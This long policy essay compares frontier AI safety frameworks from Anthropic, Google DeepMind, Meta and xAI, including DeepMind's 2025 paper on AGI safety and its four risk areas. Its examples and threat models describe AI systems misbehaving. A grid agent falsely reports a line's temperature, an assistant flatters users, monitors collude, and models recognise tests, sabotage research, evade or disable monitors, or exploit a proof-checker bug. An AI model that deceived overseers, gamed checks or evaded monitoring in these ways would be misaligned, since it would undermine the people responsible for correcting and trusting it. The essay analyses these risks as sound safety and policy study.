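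Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

METR's reviewers examined this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do. They did not think the report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. This reassurance will weaken as the models improve. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal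 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, and publishing it might well have made the race worse, but without it the public has to rely on METR's judgment about the question that matters most for the policy.

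### Was the rewrite justified?

GovAI researchers at first reacted rather negatively to version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, and would have attracted more attention than a report in which Anthropic said the risk was too high but justified a release anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports.

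They became more positive as they examined the policy. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not finish its safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and carry on, which would tempt it to play down the added risk, or openly drop the promise and offer other measures instead. They preferred the third option, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

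Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a post. GovAI describes another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. Some indirect evidence suggests this was a real problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3 removed that threshold. A critic could see this as a company changing a rule just before it had to follow it, though a defender could reply that nobody should have to make such an uncertain judgment when the answer might halt the whole company.

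Defenders of the rewrite also doubt that a pause would warn others of danger. A company may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. If it paused then, its rivals might simply take its staff and customers. This is a good reason not to decide in advance when to pause, but it does not explain why Anthropic removed the broader commitment to keep risk acceptable.

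Some critics objected less to the new policy than to the impression the old one had given. They said Anthropic had let people believe it was firmly bound to pause, which left less reason to trust its other promises. GovAI considered this skepticism understandable. It also argued that Anthropic could have made more promises on its own with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that by Anthropic's own logic the company should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include audits and speed limits. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which partly addresses GovAI's complaint that the company was "grading its own homework".

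The policy was first seriously tested in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

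Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had clear proof, which supports the argument that a company can be more candid when an admission has fewer consequences. But this admission had fewer consequences because the company had already removed the rule that might have forced it to stop. The appendix would require a delay only if Anthropic were clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful, and either would be hard to show while OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research.

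On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can evidently hold back without a binding promise, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and a pause in general release does not necessarily stop it from developing new models or using them internally. Anthropic had already recognized in October that rules about dangerous releases might need to be accompanied by rules about the speed of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to present a policy framework on the pace of AI development in January.

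## Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the risks from AGI into four areas, sets two of them aside and explains why. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, does not explain why it sets no threshold for persuasion. Thirty researchers wrote the DeepMind paper, including Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Zwetsloot.

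The paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Developers can handle most problems by releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That method fails when the first accident could be catastrophic, so the researchers want to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of it. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and had to use theory to rule that out.

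"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" does not define exactly how bad harm must be to count as severe. The destruction of humanity counts, but a fatal self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. The researchers leave the cases in between to society, which has not drawn such a line, so nobody can check whether a blackout that killed 5,000 people would be in scope. OpenAI and California do give numbers for their thresholds.

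### Grouping risks by their remedies

OpenAI and Anthropic organize their safety policies mostly by type of danger, such as biological weapons or automated research. Google DeepMind instead groups risks that similar measures could reduce. Refusing dangerous requests and checking users' identities can hinder both a terrorist who wants a pathogen and a criminal who wants malware, so both dangers count as misuse. A hostile AI system calls for other measures, so misalignment is a separate area. The researchers therefore classify risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Measures chosen this way should also work against new dangers, if somebody spots each danger in time.

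The rule splits up some familiar risks, such as loss of control, which the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, discussed under one heading. Google DeepMind counts it as misuse if somebody deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if a system escapes control and nobody wanted it to, and structural risk if people hand over one decision after another until they no longer run their own affairs. The paper has a plan for only the first two cases.

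Grouping risks by remedy makes sense for a company deciding what its engineers should build. It works badly for structural risks, which have no common remedy and so hardly form a group by the paper's own rule. The researchers put them together because they all arise from things like incentives and culture, then exclude them partly because each one needs a different approach.

### The four definitions

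- *Misuse* happens when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". Use includes modifying a system, so a thief who retrains a stolen model is misusing it.
- *Misalignment* happens when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- *Mistakes* are harmful outputs from a system that did not know they would have harmful consequences, which the developer did not intend. The system must produce them over a short enough time that its surroundings stay roughly the same, and the user must not have wanted the harm.
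- *Structural risks* are harms that no person or AI system intends, with a cause that extends over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it".

The paper's opening summary defines structural risks differently, as harms that arise from interactions between many people, organizations or AI systems and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition is close to the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, and it does not involve time.

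The two definitions usually agree, but only the second clearly covers some fast-moving harms. Suppose trading agents from hundreds of companies react to one another and crash a market in four minutes. The summary's definition applies because no single company could have prevented the crash by fixing its own agent. But people had plenty of time to counteract the cause only if it was the companies' adoption of the agents over several years, rather than the burst of trades.

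The researchers acknowledge that their areas of risk can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself to another computer, which would combine misalignment with misuse. They expect measures from both areas to help in such cases.

### What a model "knows"

The word "knowingly" matters because the plan covers misalignment but not mistakes. Google DeepMind distinguishes the two by where the reason for a harmful output lies. An *intrinsic* reason is in the model or its training, while an *extrinsic* reason is in surroundings that nobody told the model about. If a model doesn't know that the user is at a funeral and makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

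A model can "know" a reason in this sense without being able to state it. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason there. The definition therefore covers much more than lying:

- A system that assesses loan applications rejects more people from a minority group because some part of it responds to their background.
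- An assistant praises an argument when the user likes it and criticizes the same argument when the user does not, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred agreement.
- A stock-trading system earned rewards in training for profitable fraud and lost them only when it got caught. It has come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate.

A system can be misaligned without having a secret plan, but the researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it.

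In practice, it is hard to tell whether an AI system knew that its output was wrong. The paper's example of a present-day mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic post seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. This was a mistake if nothing inside the model distinguished the joke from real advice, but it would have been misalignment if a probe could have shown that the model registered the sarcasm and passed on the advice anyway. The answer alone does not show which it was, and the researchers describe interpretability research as "still quite nascent". For many failures, then, nobody can yet say for certain whether they are misalignment, which the paper covers, or mistakes, which it leaves out.

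The broad definition has an advantage, because if the reason for a harm is always in the model or its training, the developer can in principle find it by examining the model, without predicting everything that might happen after release. The researchers call this *informed oversight*. Overseers who had all of a model's knowledge and always judged its outputs correctly could rule out misalignment. They could still miss a danger that neither they nor the model had predicted, such as unexpectedly destructive properties in a new compound the model had designed.

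### One power failure in all four areas

The researchers illustrate a mistake with an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. With a few details changed, the same power cut can illustrate each of the other risk areas.

| Area | Who knew or intended what | How long the cause took | What might have prevented it |
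|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The maintenance record was on paper in a depot, and the agent never received it | Minutes | Giving the agent the record, or a fixed limit on the load |
| Misuse | A saboteur with a stolen password told the agent to overload the line | Minutes | Stricter identity checks, or a monitor that blocks the order |
| Misalignment | The agent had the record, but training had rewarded it for cheap electricity, so it used the line and reported a false temperature | Minutes | Better training, or a second system that checks the agent's reports |
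| Structural risk | Every power company followed the rules, but each cut staff and spare capacity because its rivals did, until one failed line could bring down the whole grid | Years | A rule that all companies must keep some capacity in reserve |

The definition of misalignment does not require deception like the false temperature report. Suppose the agent learned to ignore maintenance records because they hardly ever mattered in training. If it then cuts the power, it hides nothing and means no harm, but it is still misaligned because the cause lies in its training.

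In the structural case, the last part of the failure might take only seconds. A careful company could have kept more capacity, but its customers would have paid more and the rest of the grid would still have been fragile. Any of the other three events would also do more damage on a fragile grid, where a saboteur who could once have cut off a single town might now cut off a region.

An ordinary power cut would not be severe harm, so the paper would not cover it in any of the four versions. A winter power cut that lasted for weeks across a continent might count as severe harm.

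### The plan for misuse and misalignment

The researchers spend about fifty pages on measures against misuse and misalignment. Mistakes get about two pages and structural risks about one.

To address misuse, Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards where it finds them, through its Frontier Safety Framework. The safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, protecting models from theft, monitoring users, and restricting some capabilities to people the company has vetted. Staff then try to get past these safeguards as an attacker would.

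For misalignment, the researchers plan two lines of defense. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers want AI systems to help people judge answers that are hard to check. In one method, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The monitors might also be misaligned and cover for the model, so the researchers consider ways to prevent collusion.

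Google DeepMind considers its approach most similar to Anthropic's "Core Views", though it puts more weight on robust training, monitoring and security. Unlike Anthropic in 2023, it does not suggest that it might turn to structural risks if alignment proves easy.

### The exclusions and their reasons

| What the paper leaves out | The reason | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm very unlikely | Declared exclusion |
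| Structural risks | Each needs its own approach, and often new norms or institutions | Declared exclusion, with a partial handover to political discussion |
| Governance | It requires wider engagement, and the paper is about Google DeepMind's own approach | Declared exclusion |
| Goal drift | Current models seem to lack the abilities that would cause it | Deferral |
| New risks from superintelligence | Nobody knows yet what the relevant abilities will be | Deferral |
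| Harm below the severe level | Developers can observe it and then fix it | Declared exclusion, with a handover to society of where to draw the line |

Governance is a surprising item on this list, because the researchers call it "equally if not more important" than the technical measures. Their plan for misuse also depends on it, since an attacker blocked by Google DeepMind can switch to a less careful developer. The exclusion is reasonable, because a technical paper does not need a theory of regulation. But the researchers do not say who should make other developers comply, or what Google DeepMind would do if nobody did. They mostly hope the paper will help build a consensus on standards. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, includes a column for what the whole industry should do, although the policy is hedged.

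*Goal drift* means that a model's goals change while it is working. If a model developed better concepts for understanding the world, its old goals might no longer make sense in terms of those concepts, and the training that had made it safe might stop working. Similarly, a person who has sworn to do God's will and then stops believing in God has to decide what the oath still requires. The researchers thought that models were still much too weak at learning from new experience for this to happen soon, and that the design of current models limited how much step-by-step reasoning they could do. They promised no direct solution but wanted developers to keep measuring models' ability to learn, to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

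The researchers put off planning for superintelligence for a similar reason, since they expect it to have abilities they cannot yet foresee. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI will not make large sudden leaps without large increases in computing power and research. If so, dangers that are too remote to plan for now would become visible before they arose. The researchers accept that progress could still be fast, because AI may speed up AI research, but they expect it to speed up safety research at a roughly similar rate, at least in the foreseeable future.

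If this continues, earlier AI systems would help to align later ones, which the researchers call *bootstrapping*. But this requires the first line of defense, aligning the model itself, to succeed. A well-aligned model would try its best to align its successor. A misaligned model that was closely monitored and restricted might be unable to cause a disaster, but it would not necessarily do good research, and sabotage would be hard to detect. Google DeepMind could therefore contain its current models and still have no safe way to build the next ones.

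The paper also leaves out some smaller items, such as AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These omissions matter less than an assumption behind the plan for misuse, that dangerous abilities will first appear in models from large, central developers. The researchers acknowledge that such an ability might instead come from many easily copied components working together. An attacker could then rebuild any component without its safeguards.

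### Mistakes that safety engineering might not prevent

The researchers give two arguments for leaving mistakes out of their approach. The first is that engineers already test equipment and limit the damage a single error can do, which has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the same methods should work for AI. The second is that where people have to expect attacks, defenses that can stop a deliberate attacker should also stop a system that makes a mistake. The first argument is a little circular, as the researchers partly admit, because hardly anything counts as severe harm.

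They suggest four measures:

- making AI systems more capable
- keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes
- passing every action through a "shield" that checks whether it is safe
- introducing systems gradually, starting where the stakes are low

These measures are good for the agent that runs the power grid, but they look much weaker in the two settings where the researchers consider severe harm from a mistake most plausible.

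One setting is scientific research, where an AI system might invent a harmful technology without realizing it was harmful. The example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which immune systems might not recognize. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, but an AI system might discover something comparable that nobody has thought of. A shield could recognize such a danger only if it understood the discovery better than the system that made it. Introducing the technology gradually would not help much if the first sample could escape and spread. Making the system more capable would help it notice more dangers but would also enable it to create more.

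This setting is less hypothetical than in 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists research that AI has already done, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and draft patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system. Comparable output in biology would give a system many more chances to find something dangerous by accident.

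The other setting is military, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push governments to deploy AI despite the risk. The obvious measure would be to keep AI out of high-stakes military decisions, and the researchers point out that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is diplomacy rather than safety engineering, and it covers only one kind of decision. A general who fears that the enemy's AI will react faster has a reason to take people out of the process, however good the engineering advice is. This exception to the rule about mistakes is really a structural risk, and reducing it requires the governance that the paper also leaves out.

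Excluding mistakes is still sensible for most products. But the researchers' own examples suggest that ordinary safety engineering may not be enough for research and war, and they don't propose that anyone study these two cases.

### Structural risks and the time to deal with them

The researchers list problems that others have described as structural, and note that some may not amount to severe harm:

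- *For individuals*, AI companions and entertainment may take the place of real relationships, and people may lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. They may also struggle to know what to trust.
- *For societies*, AI systems may take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control, a process that Kulveit and co-authors call gradual disempowerment. Misinformation and inequality may weaken democracy, while AI surveillance makes dictatorships permanent. If everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice, a society's values may stop changing. AI systems might also be conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them.
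- *For the world*, AI may upset the balance of power, for instance by making it easier to attack another country and deny responsibility.

Some of these do not fit the definition. A structural risk is supposed to be a harm that nobody intends, but a dictator who uses AI to stay in power does so intentionally. If AI systems could suffer, a company that mistreated its own systems could stop on its own, so this would not be a structural risk by the summary's test either. The list also omits mass unemployment, although it mentions inequality and work. Competition between developers, the structural risk that OpenAI and Anthropic discuss most, is covered under governance instead.

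The researchers give several reasons for the exclusion: the problems are complicated, people disagree about what would count as a solution, a single technical fix for all or most of them is unlikely, and developers cannot easily create the norms and institutions that many solutions would require. These are good reasons for not promising a solution, but they do not show that a developer has nothing to contribute. For example, Google DeepMind decides how its own AI companions behave.

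A more serious difficulty is the belief that there is "plenty of time" to counteract structural risks. The researchers also think it plausible that automated research will lead to runaway progress, with very little calendar time to react. For technical dangers, they propose using AI to accelerate safety research as well, but parliaments and courts would not necessarily speed up at the same rate. If ten years of change happened in one year, a safety team with AI assistants might do ten years of research, but a country would still have only one year to debate a law, vote on it and find out whether it worked. Structural risks could then become more urgent than the definition suggests, even if every change were gradual by the paper's measure.

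The researchers claim that alignment can still help with the excluded areas. If developers can train a model to pursue any target they choose, governments can regulate its behavior with rules that are too vague for ordinary software. For example, a law might require an assistant to present the main sides of a political dispute fairly. Nobody could write that rule as a simple filter, but a developer with good alignment methods might be able to train a model to comply.

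This is a real benefit for several items on the list, such as moral advice, misinformation and the behavior of AI companions. But it depends on somebody passing the law and checking that developers obey it, and it does not restore a power grid's spare capacity or redistribute income. Better alignment would also help a dictatorship that required every assistant to praise the government.

### Harm that the developer intends

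The paper describes both misuse and misalignment as harm "against the intent of the developer". A mistake has harmful consequences that the developer did not intend, and nobody intends a structural harm. None of the four categories therefore covers harm that the developer intends.

A harm can fall outside all four of the paper's risk categories. Suppose a state-owned company builds an agent to run a neighboring country's power grid, sells it to that country, and has trained it to shut down the grid when it receives a secret signal. During a dispute, an official sends the signal and the lights go out. This is not misuse, because the official did not act against the developer's intent, and it is not misalignment, because the agent did what its developer trained it to do. It is not a mistake, because the agent knew what would happen, and it is not a structural risk, because the harm was deliberate.

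An engineer who adds the secret signal against the company's wishes does fit the definition of misuse, because modifying the system counts as use. The researchers want to limit how many people can reach a model's weights on their own, which would help against such an insider. The case is much less clear if the chief executive gives the order, since the chief executive normally decides what the company intends. A developer that willingly sells surveillance tools to a dictatorship also falls outside the definition, because its customer is not acting against its wishes.

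A developer may also expect a harm without intending it. For example, a company may know that its AI companion makes some users lonelier but sell it anyway to make money. The paper lists AI companions under structural risk, and competition may well make the problem worse. But if the company could protect its users by changing its own product, the summary's test would not classify the harm as structural.

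The gap is understandable because the paper is Google DeepMind's plan for protecting the world from attackers and faulty AI systems, so it assumes the company has good intentions. A developer's own safeguards also cannot reliably stop a developer with bad intentions. Stopping one requires people who do not answer to its leadership, such as inspectors and courts, or employees with the right to refuse and to report what they have seen.

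These remedies differ so much from the others that the researchers' own grouping rule would justify a fifth area. They might then have excluded it as a matter of governance, which would have left the plan unchanged but let readers know that the danger existed. The researchers admit that the four areas are not exhaustive, but they don't indicate what is missing. They openly declare nearly all their other exclusions but make this one by definition.

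Other developers have addressed misuse by AI developers more directly. OpenAI's 2025 definition of misuse refers to laws and democratic values instead of the developer's intent, so it can apply to a developer. Anthropic recommends controls that would bind even a company's chief executive, and Amodei includes AI companies among those who might seize power.

### Later work on the excluded areas

Google DeepMind's main technical safety team has largely kept to the division. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the 2025 paper the best place to read the team's "overarching vision". Nearly everything they report concerns misuse or misalignment, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, control agents inside the company and test whether models would sabotage their work. The team used to prefer methods that might work for superintelligence, but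 it now does more with current Gemini models because models like these may soon speed up AI research. This fits the idea of bootstrapping, but it means the team is still deferring the problem of superintelligence.

Others at the company have examined superintelligence more closely. Genewein and colleagues, who include Dafoe and two more of the thirty researchers, describe four ways in which AI might get there from AGI:

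- more computing power
- new kinds of AI
- large groups of cooperating agents
- AI systems that improve AI

Genewein and colleagues make the deferred problem more concrete, especially the difficulty of testing a system when people can no longer compare its answers with their own. In one study they discuss, agents were trying to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite the problem. Tests with such flaws might reward the wrong behavior as systems improve. They suggest that AI monitors could help catch this behavior, but they call keeping systems safe and aligned as they become superhuman "a significant open problem". They mainly discuss how capable AI might become, so they do not provide the safety plan that the 2025 paper postponed.

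Of the excluded areas, interactions between AI agents have received the most attention. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that dangerous abilities will come from a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that can do together what none could do alone. To produce a financial report, one agent might coordinate the work while a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyzes them. As such networks grew, they could reach general intelligence without anyone having built an AGI, and people might not notice at first.

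Testing each agent separately would not be enough, because agents that are harmless alone might still collude or fail to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense: the design of the markets where agents interact, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The first layer would separate agents from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check important actions before they took effect outside. Companies may resist this, since they mostly want agents that can buy, sell and send messages in the real world, but the proposal also allows partial separation.

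Their plan treats rules and institutions, which the 2025 paper set aside, as part of safety. It also deals with risks that develop too quickly for anyone to have "plenty of time". *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the kind of market they have in mind and adds that it could replace human workers on a large scale.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, and with support from Google.org. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders call it "insufficient" to focus only on the safety and alignment of individual models. The text of the call in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026) lists *Distributional AGI Safety* first among three papers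 that inspired it. Google DeepMind is therefore helping to fund work on a problem that its main safety plan does not cover, although the money is for technical research and will not create the norms and institutions that the 2025 paper describes as necessary.

The company has also begun to publish on economics and politics. The DeepMind Institute, which produces essays on what AGI will mean for society, has issued one that evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. In September 2026, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argued in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents, which people will have to learn to govern and live with. Such essays may give governments useful ideas, but they do not commit Google DeepMind to changing how it builds or releases its models.

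## The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's essays on society do not bind the company, but its Frontier Safety Framework sets conditions for releasing a model. Meta and xAI have similar frameworks, and all three companies published new versions between April and June 2026. Each framework covers in some detail how the company plans to handle misuse and AI systems that escape human control, but none includes a plan for structural risk. The frameworks differ most in how they treat manipulation.

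### Google DeepMind's risk domains

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has three domains for misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain combines misalignment with automated AI research. For each domain, the company identifies how a model could lead to severe harm and sets a "critical" threshold at the minimum abilities needed. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" thresholds for weapons and misalignment, which cover harm that is significant but not severe.

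Google DeepMind attributes its choice of domains to "early research" but describes no formal method for choosing them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) pointed out about an earlier version of the framework. Readers can work out from OpenAI's criteria why its framework omits slow job loss, but Google DeepMind publishes no comparable criteria.

| | February 2025 (2.0) | September 2025 (3.0) | April 2026 (3.1) |
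|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Absent | Exploratory threshold | Exploratory threshold, with stronger security |
| Misalignment | Two levels of "deceptive alignment" | The same two levels, "illustrative only" | One tracked level, with conditions for release |
| Automated AI research | A kind of misuse | A domain of its own | Merged with misalignment |

Google DeepMind (2025) included misalignment in its framework in February. Version 3.0 added manipulation as a new domain in September, although Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with misalignment when that version came out. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the misalignment levels had no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable, so the framework required no action when a model reached one.

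Version 3.1 fixed this for the lower level. A model reaches that level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from important internal uses, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

But the framework no longer includes the higher level, which applied to models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. In 2025 the company's only response to that level was "future work". Misalignment now counts as potentially severe only when a model reaches the thresholds for automated research. A model that could fool its monitors but fell below those thresholds would therefore face only the lighter process, which does not require a safety case (a structured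 argument that the remaining risk is acceptable).

A GovAI team member who reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered it a meaningful improvement. The reviewer called the misalignment threshold arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but found its definition vague. The framework also does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

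### The manipulation threshold

A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind does not list the contexts in the framework or put a number on severe harm. A model that a government used to sway every voter in a neighboring country would probably meet the first part of the definition. The second part would depend on whether a stolen election counts as severe harm in itself.

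To measure this ability, Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments on people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model that steers them explicitly or less explicitly. Afterward, they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behavior. They want to know how well manipulation works and how readily a model resorts to it.

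The framework's response begins slightly before the threshold, when an alert should prompt staff to assess how close the model is and to draw up a plan. If the model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind has to do three things before releasing it to the public:

1. It develops safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, closing abusive accounts and checking users' identities, and tests whether people can get around them.
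2. It writes a safety case.
3. Its internal reviewers decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The company also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It does not require the public-release safeguards for internal use or further development. Version 2.0 mentioned that the company might pause development until it had adequate safeguards, but later versions do not.

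Reviewers may also conclude that releasing Google DeepMind's model adds little risk if another company's public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause but, unlike Google DeepMind, promises to tell the public when it uses the clause.

### Why OpenAI decided the opposite

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but the two companies do not seem to disagree much about the danger. Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It gives these as reasons for not requiring very expensive security, whereas OpenAI considers speed and remedies when deciding whether to track a risk at all, so the same belief can lead it to set no threshold.

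Two other differences make it easier for Google DeepMind to include a risk in its framework. It is willing to set an "exploratory" threshold while it works out how to measure the danger, and it does not define severe harm only by deaths, injuries and financial loss.

The law may also have played a part, since harmful manipulation is a category in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI put manipulation in a separate compliance document, while Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. This is only a possible explanation, because Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new threshold builds on Google DeepMind's own research into manipulation. OpenAI also warns, in almost the same words as Google DeepMind, that its approach to manipulation may change substantially.

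Google DeepMind's decision to set a threshold is still the better one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, but Google DeepMind's safeguards include monitoring too. With a threshold, somebody also has to show at a defined point that the safeguards are good enough.

However, the threshold is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns "threat actors" who misuse a model. It would not clearly apply if Google itself trained an assistant to favor a political candidate. The company's 2025 technical paper has the same gap.

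### Meta's criteria and their exceptions

Meta (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than on "a wide range of theoretical risks". To be included, a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew on these four criteria two months later. Meta did not separately require a risk to be measurable, as OpenAI does, but it had to be able to simulate at least one scenario leading to the outcome. It set no numerical threshold for how severe a catastrophe must be. Mowshowitz criticized the requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable when Meta proposed it.

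In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the four criteria but corrects a weakness in "net new". In 2025, Meta compared its models with "existing tools", which would eventually have included other AI models. It now compares them with what people could do without general-purpose AI, which is close to OpenAI's baseline.

Meta also writes that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that these are still serious but it deals with them through other processes. OpenAI's criteria only imply the same position. Meta does not name the processes. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions other policies on violence, child safety, crime and ideological balance, none of which would obviously deal with mass unemployment.

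The new framework adds loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and having no feasible way to regain it. Instead of listing the disasters that might follow, Meta looks at two safeguards that would probably have to fail first:

- *Testing before release.* New abilities might appear faster than staff can test for them, or a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test.
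- *Monitoring during use.* A model might disable its monitors, or hide its behavior from them.

The first danger can arise without a misaligned model, because a company could lose track of what its models can do by developing them too quickly. Competition would make this more likely.

Meta starts with fairly simple tests, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or pursue a hidden side task without doing its main task much worse. If a model passes any of these, Meta runs more realistic tests. Meta reported in April that its Muse Spark model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

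Loss of control fits the four criteria only because of how Meta describes it. Meta assumes that a catastrophe "would eventually materialize" without identifying a particular one, and the harm is irremediable because the definition says that people cannot regain control. One could make a similar case for manipulation, along the lines of Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's criteria.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has no domain for manipulation in its framework and does not explain why. Its cybersecurity domain includes mass fraud, such as "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend their victims over a long period before taking their money. The abilities it lists include running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts. The framework would cover criminals using such accounts to steal people's savings, but it has no scenario in which a government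 uses them to swing an election.

At the critical level, "stop development" has become "develop with mitigations", and at the high level, "do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations". This weakens the framework less than the wording suggests, because the 2025 version also let Meta continue once it had adequate safeguards. Meta has meanwhile made the thresholds easier to reach. A model used to be critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it can be critical if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to one.

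### xAI's two categories and vanishing numbers

In a first draft, xAI (2025) divided AI risk into malicious use and loss of control and promised an update within three months. In August, six months after the draft, xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework, which kept this division. In December, the company renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said that it complied with California's law.

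The December version had concrete measures for both categories. Against malicious use, xAI (2025) identified steps needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, and used AI filters to block help with them. It would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to refuse, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

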